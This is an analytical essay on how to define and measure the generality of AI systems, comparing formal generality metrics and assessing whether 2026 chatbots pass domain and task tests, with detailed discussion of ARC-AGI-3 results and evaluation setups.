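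Centaur covers three of the first four domains and has neither senses nor limbs, so it scores 0.375 under the formula. With equal weights for all five domains, it would score 0.6. If language were then split into three domains (comprehension, vocabulary and grammar, and reading and writing), Centaur would cover five of seven and score 0.71. Each choice is defensible, and together they nearly double the score.

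Even if everyone agreed on a list of domains, they would still have to decide how many a machine must master. Kyambadde thinks that requiring as many as humans master is clearly human-centred and may be too demanding, while any other number seems arbitrary. For example, it would be hard to justify requiring ten domains rather than nine.

Kyambadde's preference for competence that a system acquires for itself still requires a judgment about where a domain ends, although it seems to remove the need to decide whether grinding and brewing are one domain or two. The game learner MuZero acquired its competence for itself, but Kyambadde says that its games are all simple and two-dimensional, and that it is general only "within a strict domain". That may well be right, but it depends on where the boundary of the domain is drawn. A test of learning still needs some account of how different the new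 task must be from the old ones.

In *Why Artificial Intelligence Needs a Task Theory* (2016), Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues argue that AI lacks a theory of tasks. An aeronautical engineer who changes the wind speed in a simulation understands what the change means for the aircraft, but an AI researcher who switches from board games to question answering has no comparable way to tell how different the two are. They want a theory that would let researchers compare tasks, break them into parts, build new tasks from those parts, and estimate the time and energy each task takes.

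One of their ideas would help with the coffee robot. It is to calculate the fraction of a machine's possible action sequences that would complete the task, which is the chance that a machine acting at random would succeed. When one task follows another, the fractions multiply. If the chance is 1 in 100 for grinding and 1 in 50 for brewing, it is 1 in 5,000 for making coffee, whether we list coffee-making as one task or two. Nobody could then improve a system's score by dividing its work into more tasks.

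However, the fraction measures how hard a task is to complete by luck, and two equally hard tasks may have nothing else in common. So it can't show whether grinding and brewing belong to the same domain. Listing every sequence of actions is also feasible only for very small tasks. Thórisson and colleagues said in 2016 that work on a full theory had only just begun.

### Averaging over tasks

Another approach is to drop domains altogether and measure performance over a weighted collection of tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, define the generality of a model in this way:

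$$E_G(M) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}[f_M(t)]$$

- $M$ is the model.
- $t$ is a task.
- $Q$ is the task distribution, which gives the probability of meeting each task.
- $f_M(t)$ is the model's score on task $t$, from 0 to 1.
- $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim Q}$ means the average over tasks, with each task weighted by its probability.

Weighting tasks addresses the problem of splitting them into ever smaller ones. If coffee-making has 10% of the weight and we split it into grinding and brewing, the two parts share that 10%. The robot's generality stays the same as long as its scores on the parts average out to its score on the whole.

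Somebody has to choose how much weight each kind of task gets in a system's average score, and that choice can change which system ranks higher. Suppose system A scores 0.95 on text tasks and 0.20 on physical tasks, while system B scores 0.70 and 0.60. If 90% of tasks are textual, A's average is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, and B's is 0.69. If only half are textual, A's average falls to 0.575, below B's 0.65.

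| | Text tasks | Physical tasks | Average if 90% are text | Average if half are text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.875 | 0.575 |
| System B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

A is well ahead with the first set of weights and behind with the second. The ranking reverses when about 62% of tasks are textual. We could weight tasks by how often people do them, how much they pay for them, or how much harm a failure would do, and these choices would probably give different rankings.

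Dhar and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition needs no permanent list of core tasks. Evaluators need only "a diverse and representative sample of tasks" at the time of the test, and can add new tasks as they arise. This does improve on fixed benchmarks, which developers can train for. But a sample has to be representative of some larger set, and evaluators have no list of all tasks to draw from in the way that pollsters can draw a fair sample of voters from an electoral roll.

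An average also doesn't show where a system fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems can have the same average even if one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest.

### Plotting success against difficulty

Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define generality by the difficulty of tasks instead of their domain. Any system has limited resources, so it will find some tasks too hard. They call a system fully general if it can do every task up to some level of difficulty, whatever its subject. A specialist can do some very hard tasks but fails at easy ones outside its speciality.

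They distrust comparisons by domain because the result depends on how the questions are grouped. In their example, two imaginary systems attempt six tasks of four questions each, and both average 0.625. The first looks more general when the questions are grouped by task, because it gets at least one right in every task while the second fails two tasks completely. When the same 24 questions are grouped into four subject areas, the first system gets every question in one area wrong. When they are sorted by difficulty, the second reliably answers the easy questions and fails only as they get harder, while the first is equally erratic at every level. The second is more general by their measure.

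To calculate the measure, they plot the system's success rate $\psi(h)$, which runs from 0 to 1, against difficulty $h$. They then work out four quantities:

- **Capability**, $\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh$, is the area under the curve. It shows roughly how far up the scale of difficulty the system gets.
- **The moment**, $M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$, counts each success in proportion to its difficulty. For a given capability, it is larger when more of the successes are on hard tasks.
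- **Spread**, $S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}$, is zero when the system succeeds at everything up to some level and at nothing beyond it.
- **Generality** is $1/S$, so less spread means more generality.

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equal numbers of tasks at every level. One system solves every task up to difficulty 5 and none above it. Its capability is 5 and its moment is 12.5, so its spread is √(25 − 25) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another system solves half of the tasks at every level. Its capability is also 5, but its moment is 25, so its spread is √(50 − 25) = 5 and its generality is 0.2. The table adds a third system, which solves only the harder half of the tasks.

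| System | Average score | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every easy task and no hard one | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Solves half of the tasks at every level | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Solves every hard task and no easy one | 0.5 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

Dhar and colleagues also recommend this measure, but they calculate spread differently, using how far a system's successes lie from the average difficulty of those successes. Under their formula, the first and third systems score as equally general because their successes are equally tightly bunched, whereas the original formula gives the two systems different scores.

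The measure is close to the ordinary meaning of "independence". If a system's generality is high, its failures depend mainly on a task's difficulty and little on the task's subject. Users can also predict which tasks it will solve, because a completely general system that solves one task will solve every easier one.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried the measure on letter series, puzzles in which the solver continues or completes a sequence of letters. They compared 48 people with 12 computer programs. Two programs that looked for arithmetic patterns did very well overall but were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for but failed on simple series that followed other patterns.

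A high score on Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' measure of generality doesn't guarantee much breadth. A mammogram reader that got every easy scan right and every hard one wrong would score as infinitely general on a test of only mammograms. The measure doesn't require dividing tasks into domains, but someone still has to choose a wide range of tasks for the test. A system that could do only the easiest tasks would also get a perfect score. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues intend this, since they want to separate generality from capability, and they report both.

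The result also depends on how the evaluator measures difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species, using two definitions of a difficult flower. Under the first, a flower was difficult if many of the flowers most similar to it belonged to other species, and under the second, if a decision tree needed many steps to classify it. A different program was the most general under each definition. More capable programs tended to be less general under the first definition (a correlation of −0.32) and very slightly more general under the second (0.11).

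If two definitions of difficulty can give different results for flowers, it will be much harder to rate answering a legal question and making a cup of coffee on one scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues suggest that a universal measure of difficulty may be possible. Evaluators can also rate a task's difficulty by how many other systems fail at it, but a system's score may then depend on which other systems they choose.

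The experiments also left out transfer, which means using what was learned on one task to do better on another. They measured only what people, animals and programs could already do. In principle, evaluators could apply the same formula to tasks that require learning something new. Difficulty would then depend on how much help the learner gets and what it already knows. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe this extension as a full research programme for the coming years. For now, the measure suits the coverage version of the task test better than the learning version.

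### Does "general" mean anything by itself?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that it doesn't. In Majumdar's framework, nobody can call an agent an AGI until they have specified four things:

- the family of tasks;
- how much weight each task has;
- how to score performance;
- what resources the agent may use, such as computing power, time and practice.

The agent must then satisfy nine conditions, including breadth, adaptation to new tasks, transfer and robustness. For breadth, it must reach a chosen score on tasks that carry, say, 95% of the weight. Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI without these specifications are undefined rather than false, and that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are "category errors" unless they state the tasks and the scoring.

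The basic point is sound, and the examples with Centaur and the text tasks illustrate it. Resources also matter, since a system may pass with a day for each task but fail with a minute. But several of Majumdar's theorems are weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

Majumdar shows that an agent can count as an AGI under one set of weights and fail under another. The proof uses two extreme sets, one with all the weight on a task the agent does well and the other with all the weight on a task it does badly. Nobody would use either to judge generality. A chess program would satisfy the breadth condition if chess were the only task, which suggests that the framework needs to require a minimum variety of tasks. The text example shows that verdicts can also change between sensible sets of weights, which the theorem doesn't establish.

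The paper also claims that "arbitrarily small" changes in the weights can make an agent lose its AGI status, but the theorem requires the change to be larger than the failure rate the definition allows. Suppose an agent may fail on 5% of tasks by weight and currently fails on 1%. It would lose its status only if more than 4% of the weight moved from tasks it can do to tasks it can't. A tiny change is enough only if the agent is already at the limit, and that is true of any test with a pass mark. Majumdar's argument against universal robustness has a similar flaw. Majumdar counts any chance of a serious drop in performance as a violation, although the robustness condition explicitly allows some, so the proof works only if the allowance is zero.

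In another theorem, Majumdar proves that, for a finite list of tasks, the lowest average an agent can get under any choice of weights equals its score on its worst task, because someone could put all the weight on that task. An agent that reaches the required score on every task on the list will therefore pass with any weights. This gives a standard of AGI that is independent of the weights, although Majumdar infers that there can't be one. The standard is very demanding and depends on the list, but it is defined. The ten-faculty profile that Burnell and colleagues propose avoids averaging in a similar way.

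Majumdar's result on transfer limits the expected gap between an agent's average score on the $n$ tasks it practised on and its average score over all tasks in the same distribution. The expected gap is at most $\sqrt{2I/n}$, where $I$ measures how much the trained agent depends on the particular tasks it practised. If $I$ is 2, the limit is 0.2 with 100 tasks and 0.02 with 10,000. Evaluators can use this limit to judge how far to trust a set of results, but it doesn't show how far an ability can carry over to tasks of a different kind.

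Majumdar uses Rice's theorem, a result about the limits of computation, to argue that no program can certify AGI. The theorem rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible program. It doesn't prevent evaluators from testing a particular system, or even proving something about it. With a finite list of tasks and a time limit, they could run the system on every task.

### Choosing a reference machine

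Legg and Hutter's measure weights every computable environment by its simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest program for it. That length depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the program, so the weights are still partly arbitrary.

Changing the machine changes every program length by at most a fixed number of bits, which hardly matters for many purposes. It matters here because a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

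Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much the choice of weights for different environments can distort an agent's score. In one environment they describe, the agent's first action leads either to "heaven", where it gets the maximum reward for ever, or to "hell", where it gets nothing for ever. The weights can be chosen so that this environment counts for 99.9% of the total. An agent that happens to start with the right action then scores above 0.999, while one that starts with the wrong action scores below 0.001, however well it does in every other environment.

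With a more elaborate version of this trick, any policy that a computer can follow can get a nearly perfect score. The dominant environment behaves normally while the agent follows the chosen policy and cuts off all reward once the agent departs from it. An agent that does nothing can therefore rank near the top. AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but the trick can put it near the bottom of the ranking on another machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that scores on this measure are "entirely subjective".

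Leike and Hutter admit that their reference machines are unnatural, but they don't know of a natural one to require instead. They describe a 2010 attempt to find one by comparing how easily machines can simulate each other, which failed because the calculation has no stable solution. Another proposal is to allow only machines that can translate easily to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. These results show that the mathematics can't determine the weights. They don't show that the ranking is wrong on ordinary programming languages, where heaven-and-hell environments have no special advantage.

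### Clear cases without a clear boundary

Many useful words have no exact boundary, and "general" may be one of them. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald, but we can still recognize clear cases. Similarly, a person is more general than a system that reads mammograms on any reasonable list of tasks, even if we don't know how many domains coffee-making involves. *AI Evaluation* (2014) describes a gradual hierarchy, from specific tasks at the bottom to all possible cognitive tasks at the top, in which merging two classes of tasks produces a more general class. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues also treat generality as a matter of degree.

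*Extended Intelligence* (2022) is more sceptical. It argues that people can describe the same task in different ways and that tasks change with their context, so we can properly analyse intelligence only for particular tasks. But it accepts that some agents develop strategies that apply to many tasks while others specialise. The two tests are meant to detect this difference, which can exist even if no single number measures it.

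Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. System A, which scores 0.95 on text and 0.20 on physical tasks, is ahead of a system that scores 0.70 and 0.15, whatever share of tasks is physical. This suggests a rule for clear comparisons: one system is ahead of another if it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

Suppose one agent ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every task and better on some. Leike and Hutter prove that this rule fails if "every task" means every computable environment. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment leads them to a point where they choose different actions, then gives endless reward for the first agent's choice and none for the second's. Another environment does the reverse. Neither agent does at least as well as the other in every environment, so the rule can't rank even a person above a program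 that does nothing.

The reply about vague boundaries therefore works only if we first exclude most of the environments that mathematics allows. That seems reasonable, since nobody needs a machine to do well in an environment designed only to penalize it. But "general" then means "general over the tasks people might care about". Chollet accepted something similar when he compared machines with humans over the range of tasks that humans can handle. This standard depends on human interests, but it isn't arbitrary in the way that Leike and Hutter's reference machines are.

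The domain test is more reliable for excluding narrow systems than for identifying general ones. A system that only reads mammograms fails under any sensible division of domains, but a coffee robot may pass if the evaluator counts grinding and brewing as separate domains. A pass is stronger evidence of generality if it holds under several reasonable ways of dividing and weighting the tasks. When it doesn't, as with systems A and B, separate scores for text and physical tasks are more informative than an average because readers can apply their own weights.

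## Do today's chatbots pass the tests?

The best chatbots of late 2026 seem to pass both tests, because they can discuss any subject people write about and users give them tasks that no engineer prepared them for. People who think chatbots fail usually give one of four reasons: chatbots only produce text, they only predict the next word, they stop learning when their training ends, or their abilities are too uneven to count as general. Some of the evidence changed a great deal during 2026, so the date of a criticism matters.

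### "They only produce text"

This was a fair description of GPT-4 when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) noted in *One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI* that ChatGPT could take in images when it ran on GPT-4. But the jobs they listed for it, such as translating, summarising and paraphrasing, all turned text into text. On the form reading of the domain test, it failed for the same reason as the translation program.

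The method behind chatbots isn't restricted to text. A language model produces a series of tokens, each chosen from a fixed list. In a text model the tokens stand for words or pieces of words, but engineers can make them stand for other things.

- **Computer actions** are the easiest case, because a model can write them as text, such as "click at 412, 96". Ordinary software carries out the click and sends back a picture of the new screen.
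- **Images** need a list of standard patches, each with a number. The model outputs patch numbers in order, and a second program turns them into a picture.
- **Robot movements** need a list of positions. Suppose a robot's elbow turns through 180 degrees and engineers divide that range into 1,024 steps of about 0.18 degrees. If the model outputs step 700, the elbow moves to 123 degrees.

Prudkov points out that these models process only discrete information. This is not a barrier in itself, because engineers can make the discrete steps as fine as a task requires.

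DeepMind's Gato showed in 2022 that a single network could handle text, pictures, button presses and joint movements by treating them all as one long sequence. *Closer to AGI?* (Loukides, 2022) says it could chat, label images, play many games and operate a robot, among about 600 tasks in all. It was generally worse at them than single-purpose models. Its achievement was mainly the range of tasks it covered, since it had learned from recorded examples of them.

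Commercial chatbots now do much more than write. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of its new flagship model, describes the model filling in online forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing software. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

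Chatbots are further behind at physical work. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 41% on the robotics benchmark Ember-0 in November 2026, up from a previous best of 20%. Progress is fast, but the domain test requires useful outputs, and a robot that often fails is of limited use in a kitchen. Some physical jobs also need quick reactions. A model that thinks for several seconds before each move can fill in an online form but is too slow to catch a cup sliding off a counter. None of these results shows that a chatbot connected to a robot could pass Wozniak's proposed test of making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

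### "They only predict the next word"

If predicting the next token is a chatbot's only task, then it seems to be narrow by definition, however many subjects it covers. Prediction is indeed how developers begin training a language model. Zhang and colleagues give the formula:

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{n-1})$$

- $x$ is a piece of text, and $x_1$ to $x_n$ are its tokens in order.
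- $p(x_2 \mid x_1)$ is the probability that the model gives to the second token once it has seen the first.
- $p(x)$ is the probability of the whole text, which is the product of all these.

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its output, so that real text gets a higher probability.

However, a training objective is different from the abilities a system develops when trained on it. If a text contains "17 × 24 =", the next token should be 408. No model can memorise every possible product, so one that has learned to multiply will predict such texts better than one that hasn't. The same is largely true of legal arguments, computer code and translations.

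The objection is wrong because predicting tokens isn't what makes a program narrow. Many translation programs also produce their output one token at a time, but they can only translate a question, while a chatbot can answer it.

The objection also relies on an outdated description of training. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained leading models to reason at length before answering, rewarding them for correct answers rather than for matching existing text.

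The need for task-by-task training declined across earlier models. For most uses, OpenAI's GPT-1 (2018) needed further training on each kind of task, so it failed the stricter versions of the task test. GPT-2 (2019) attempted tasks without that step. Zhang and colleagues report that it set records on seven of eight language datasets without training on them, though it was still poor at answering questions.

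Later models handle new instructions through **in-context learning**, which means picking up a task from the prompt with no change to the parameters. Suppose a florist records orders in a private code and tells a chatbot that "3R/w/fri" means three roses, wrapped, for Friday, and that "12T/b/mon" means twelve tulips, boxed, for Monday. The chatbot can then read "5R/b/fri" as five roses, boxed, for Friday, although nobody trained it on this code.

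This works because the model's prediction depends on everything earlier in the prompt. For each new token, the network calculates how relevant each earlier token is and combines their information in proportion to that relevance, a process called attention. The two examples therefore change what the model predicts after "5R/b/fri", although its parameters stay the same.

In-context learning fits the redesign criterion well. The florist has used instruction and demonstration, ordinary inputs that a new assistant would also need. In-context learning would still fall short of Kriuk's stricter standard.

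*From General Reasoning to Domain Expertise* (Alsagheer, Lu and colleagues, 2025) notes that some researchers see in-context learning as a sign of reasoning and others see it as superficial pattern matching. The florist's code can't settle the disagreement, because the training data probably contains many similar codes. A better test would use tasks unlike anything in the training data.

Some critics deny that any transfer happens. In September 2025, Armitage's *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* classed text-generating systems among those that can't transfer knowledge between domains or generalise beyond their specific task. That was wrong for chatbots, given what GPT-2 had done six years earlier.

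### "They stop learning when training ends"

A chatbot's parameters don't change as it reads the florist's orders. If the florist opens a new conversation the next day and the product has saved nothing from the old one, the chatbot will not know the code. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage on the ten-ability test in *A Definition of AGI*, partly for this kind of reason.

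The missing ability is **continual learning**, acquiring one skill after another while keeping the earlier ones. It is hard for neural networks because the same parameters support many skills. Training on a new task changes those parameters and can badly damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Developers mostly work around the problem by storing text outside the parameters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, handled long jobs in July 2026. Both kept the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation and replaced the conversation with a summary when it grew too long. Neither step changes the model, which has to read the stored text again to use it.

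Notes work well for anything that a person or model can put into words, including the florist's code. They probably work less well for skills that come from long practice, such as recognising a faulty engine by its sound. The model also has to reread its notes each time it uses them.

Some systems do change their parameters while they work. In test-time training, a system trains briefly on the examples in a problem before answering it. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that this technique reached 53.5% in a 2024 competition on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed. But solving one puzzle this way doesn't by itself let a system accumulate skills.

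Companies also train new models often. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 in July 2026, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. Each release can have lasting skills the previous one lacked. But the company chooses what to train, so the florist can't count on the code being included. Under the redesign criterion, this retraining is closer to engineers improving the system than to the system learning on the job.

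A chatbot with frozen parameters doesn't automatically fail the task test, because the test doesn't require it to remember the task next month. Frozen parameters matter more for work that a person learns over weeks or months, and for definitions such as Shanahan's that require a human range of learning.

### "They are too uneven to be general"

Mowshowitz complained in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also reports, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), that Ethan Mollick, who writes about the uses of AI, called Claude Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI". Such unevenness matters for generality as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues measure it, because a system loses marks if it succeeds at hard tasks while failing easy ones.

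A chatbot may also look less uneven than it is, because developers have trained it on most of the tasks people usually set it. *ARC-AGI-3* tries to avoid this with small games the player has never seen. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and has a few controls, but gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable objects, so the player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then plan a solution.

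This is close to a direct test of task-independence, if task-independence is understood in terms of learning. The foundation describes general intelligence as the ability to deal with problems that a system "was not specifically designed or trained for".

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level that a system completes, it earns roughly

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where $h$ is the number of actions a strong human player needed and $a$ is the number the system used. A system that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. A low score can therefore hide some success.

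*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

When the foundation released the games in March 2026, the best of the four leading models it listed scored 0.5%. Scores then rose quickly. In the table, the standard test setup is ARC Prize's own software, instructions and tools for testing a model.

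| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, on the easier public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | Probably 97.7% |

ARC Prize's results table doesn't specify the setup behind Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%. The table's figure for GPT-6.2 comes from the setup adapted for OpenAI's models, so Fable's probably comes from a similar one.

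### Does a better setup count as redesign?

If GPT-6.2 Astra needed a special setup to score 100%, engineers may have had to prepare it for the task, depending on what the setup does.

OpenAI found in July that the standard setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every action, keeping its past moves and some brief notes. It also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A full grid has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square, the history could hold only about 42 grids. A human takes about 50 actions to finish one level of a public game, so the start of a level could be deleted before a model finished it.

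The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, describes the standard setup as letting a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, so by then the main difference was that the adapted setup kept the full reasoning rather than chosen notes. Neither setup, as described, contains strategies for the games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it says it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and Codex, where they help with work of every kind.

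Memory made a large difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to none, about 34 points higher than its score on the standard setup at maximum effort. But the setup can't fully explain the score, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar settings, even though its games were easier.

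Other setups come much closer to redesign. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build setups around three public games, then tried them on the other games. With one of these setups, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. People had supplied a strategy that suited some games but not others.

Competition entries raise the same problem. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small language model that writes and runs code to work out what to do in each game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs then won the full competition with 72.56%. That is close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% on the standard setup, although the two results may come from different sets of private games. A team that builds an entry for these games has done much of the adapting itself, so a similar score from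 its entry is weaker evidence of task-independence.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize defends the standard setup as the fair way to compare models from different companies, and it seems reasonable for that purpose. But the question here is whether people can give a chatbot a new task without redesigning the chatbot. Its memory settings are part of the product, so if the same settings work for a tax form and an unfamiliar game, nobody has redesigned anything for the game. In that case the adapted score is more relevant, and comparing it with the standard score shows how much the result depends on memory.

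A more serious doubt is whether models do well because they have trained on similar puzzles. The foundation believes that developers had trained their models on a lot of material resembling its earlier puzzles, intentionally or not. Gemini 3 once used the puzzles' colour code correctly in its reasoning although nobody had told it the code. By November 2026, developers had had eight months to train on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. The private games are deliberately different from the public ones, so models can't simply memorise the answers, but training on thousands of similar games could still help.

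Success at games outside the benchmark would reduce this doubt. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. This is only modest evidence, because the game is a sequel and the training data probably included a great deal about the original.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the ARC-AGI-3 result impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Marcus mainly questioned how robust the new ability is. Games with clear wins can't test that, because much ordinary work has no clear win. Mowshowitz's complaint two months later suggests the worry was reasonable.

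### Trouble with seeing

The low score in March may be partly due to the grid format rather than an inability to learn. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, although it had scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is rough, because some of the original puzzles are spatial by nature, the public games are easier than the private ones, and clearing a level doesn't show that the model did so efficiently. Still, the result suggests that the model could discover unfamiliar rules when it didn't have to find them in a grid.

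The setup raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, and *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that perception can't be what limits a model that can solve a game with the right strategy. But the setup may have supplied some of the perception as well as the strategy. ARC Prize describes it as similar to Tufa Labs' entry, which converts the state of the game into variables that a program can inspect.

Perception is also the main weakness on ordinary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, chosen because some model had already got them wrong. The five best models still answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be correct across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

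Occasional random slips could produce a fall of that size even if the models had no large blind spots. A system that is right 97% of the time on each try would be right five times in a row only about 86% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text. So in November 2026, a chatbot that could do research mathematics might still misread a simple picture.

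### Do chatbots' abilities rise together?

Uneven abilities can still be related. Researchers can compare many language models to look for a general factor like the one psychologists inferred in people.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found that the scores rose together strongly enough to support a general factor. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, analysed benchmark scores in 2025 and also found one large component that most of the benchmarks shared. A smaller component separated models better at acting as agents from models better at mathematics and vision.

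Alsagheer and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, that narrow and broad abilities are disconnected. They gave six models 1,000 questions from American bar exam materials and 240 items from classic reasoning puzzles, and found no significant correlation between the two kinds of score in any model.

Their result is weaker than it sounds. They calculated a separate correlation for each model, ranging from −0.11 to 0.29, and the significance figures they report fit only seven pairs of scores per model. With seven pairs, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 to count as significant, so they could easily have missed a real link. There is also no natural way to pair a model's score on property law with its score on a logic puzzle.

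The averages suggest that models that do better in law also tend to do better on the puzzles. GPT-4 averaged 64.57 in law and 61.29 on the puzzles, while Mistral averaged 36.51 and 31.84. Across all six models, the two averages correlate at about 0.83. Six models are too few to establish much, but the result agrees with the larger studies.

Even a strong correlation between scores in two subjects doesn't show that learning one helps with the other. Newer models usually have more training in both law and logic, for example, so both scores would rise even if training in one did nothing for the other. Thomson's dice also show that scores can rise together without any single general ability behind them.

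To test for transfer, researchers have to train a model in one area and measure it in another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 models given further training in reasoning. Most of those that improved at mathematics did not improve much elsewhere. The researchers then trained versions of one model on mathematics alone and found that transfer depended on the training method. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, generally improved in other areas too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often lost some of their other abilities.

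GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 looks like transfer too. ARC Prize found that the model wrote each game's rules as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning moves. Those habits resemble programming, and training on code may well have produced them. Nobody can tell from the games alone, because that would require comparing Astra with a version that wasn't trained on code.

Transfer also has limits, although it isn't clear how wide they are. *ARC-AGI-3* argued in spring 2026 that models reason well only in areas where they have enough background knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly during training, as in mathematics and code. *What if LLMs are mostly crystallized intelligence?* similarly suggests that training builds learned skill much more effectively than the ability to handle something new. The September and November scores count against the strongest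 versions of both claims, unless training on similar games explains those scores.

### A verdict on each reading

The verdicts below are for the best chatbots available in November 2026.

| Reading of the test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Domain test, by subject | Pass | They give useful answers on nearly any subject that people write about |
| Domain test, by form | Partial pass | They produce text, code and computer actions well, but physical work is still unreliable |
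| Task test, by coverage | Pass | They do a very wide range of tasks without separate training for each |
| Task test, by learning | Pass for short tasks, unproven for long ones | They can learn an unfamiliar game from experience, but keep what they learn only as text |

The result for subjects is the most secure, because chatbots would pass under almost any way of dividing subjects into domains. The result for form depends more on how forms are counted and weighted. Chatbots pass nearly completely if text, code, spreadsheets and web pages count as four forms, but they do well on only half the test if physical work gets half the weight.

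Whether chatbots pass the test of learning depends on how long a task takes to master. Most ARC-AGI-3 games take a person a few minutes, and the foundation designed them for sessions of about 20 minutes at most. A chatbot's notes and stored reasoning can cover a session that short. Learning a trade takes years, and a high score on short games is little evidence about whether notes could replace that much practice.

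The verdict on learning also doesn't apply to every chatbot. In ARC Prize's results for October and November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.6% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. These models can discuss as many subjects as their larger rivals, so an ordinary conversation would reveal little of the difference.

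## Why do diagnostic systems fail the tests, and does it matter?

Diagnostic software is a standard example of narrow AI, and some of it has proved useful in large trials. One such product, Transpara, reads mammograms from breast cancer screening.

### From mammogram to risk score

A screening examination normally produces four images, two of each breast. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, which used an early version of Transpara, describes how the software turns them into a score:

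1. A first set of image classifiers and neural networks searches for suspicious spots, which may be specks of calcium or masses of soft tissue.
2. A second set of networks rates each spot.
3. The software combines the ratings into a single score for the examination, from 1 to 10.

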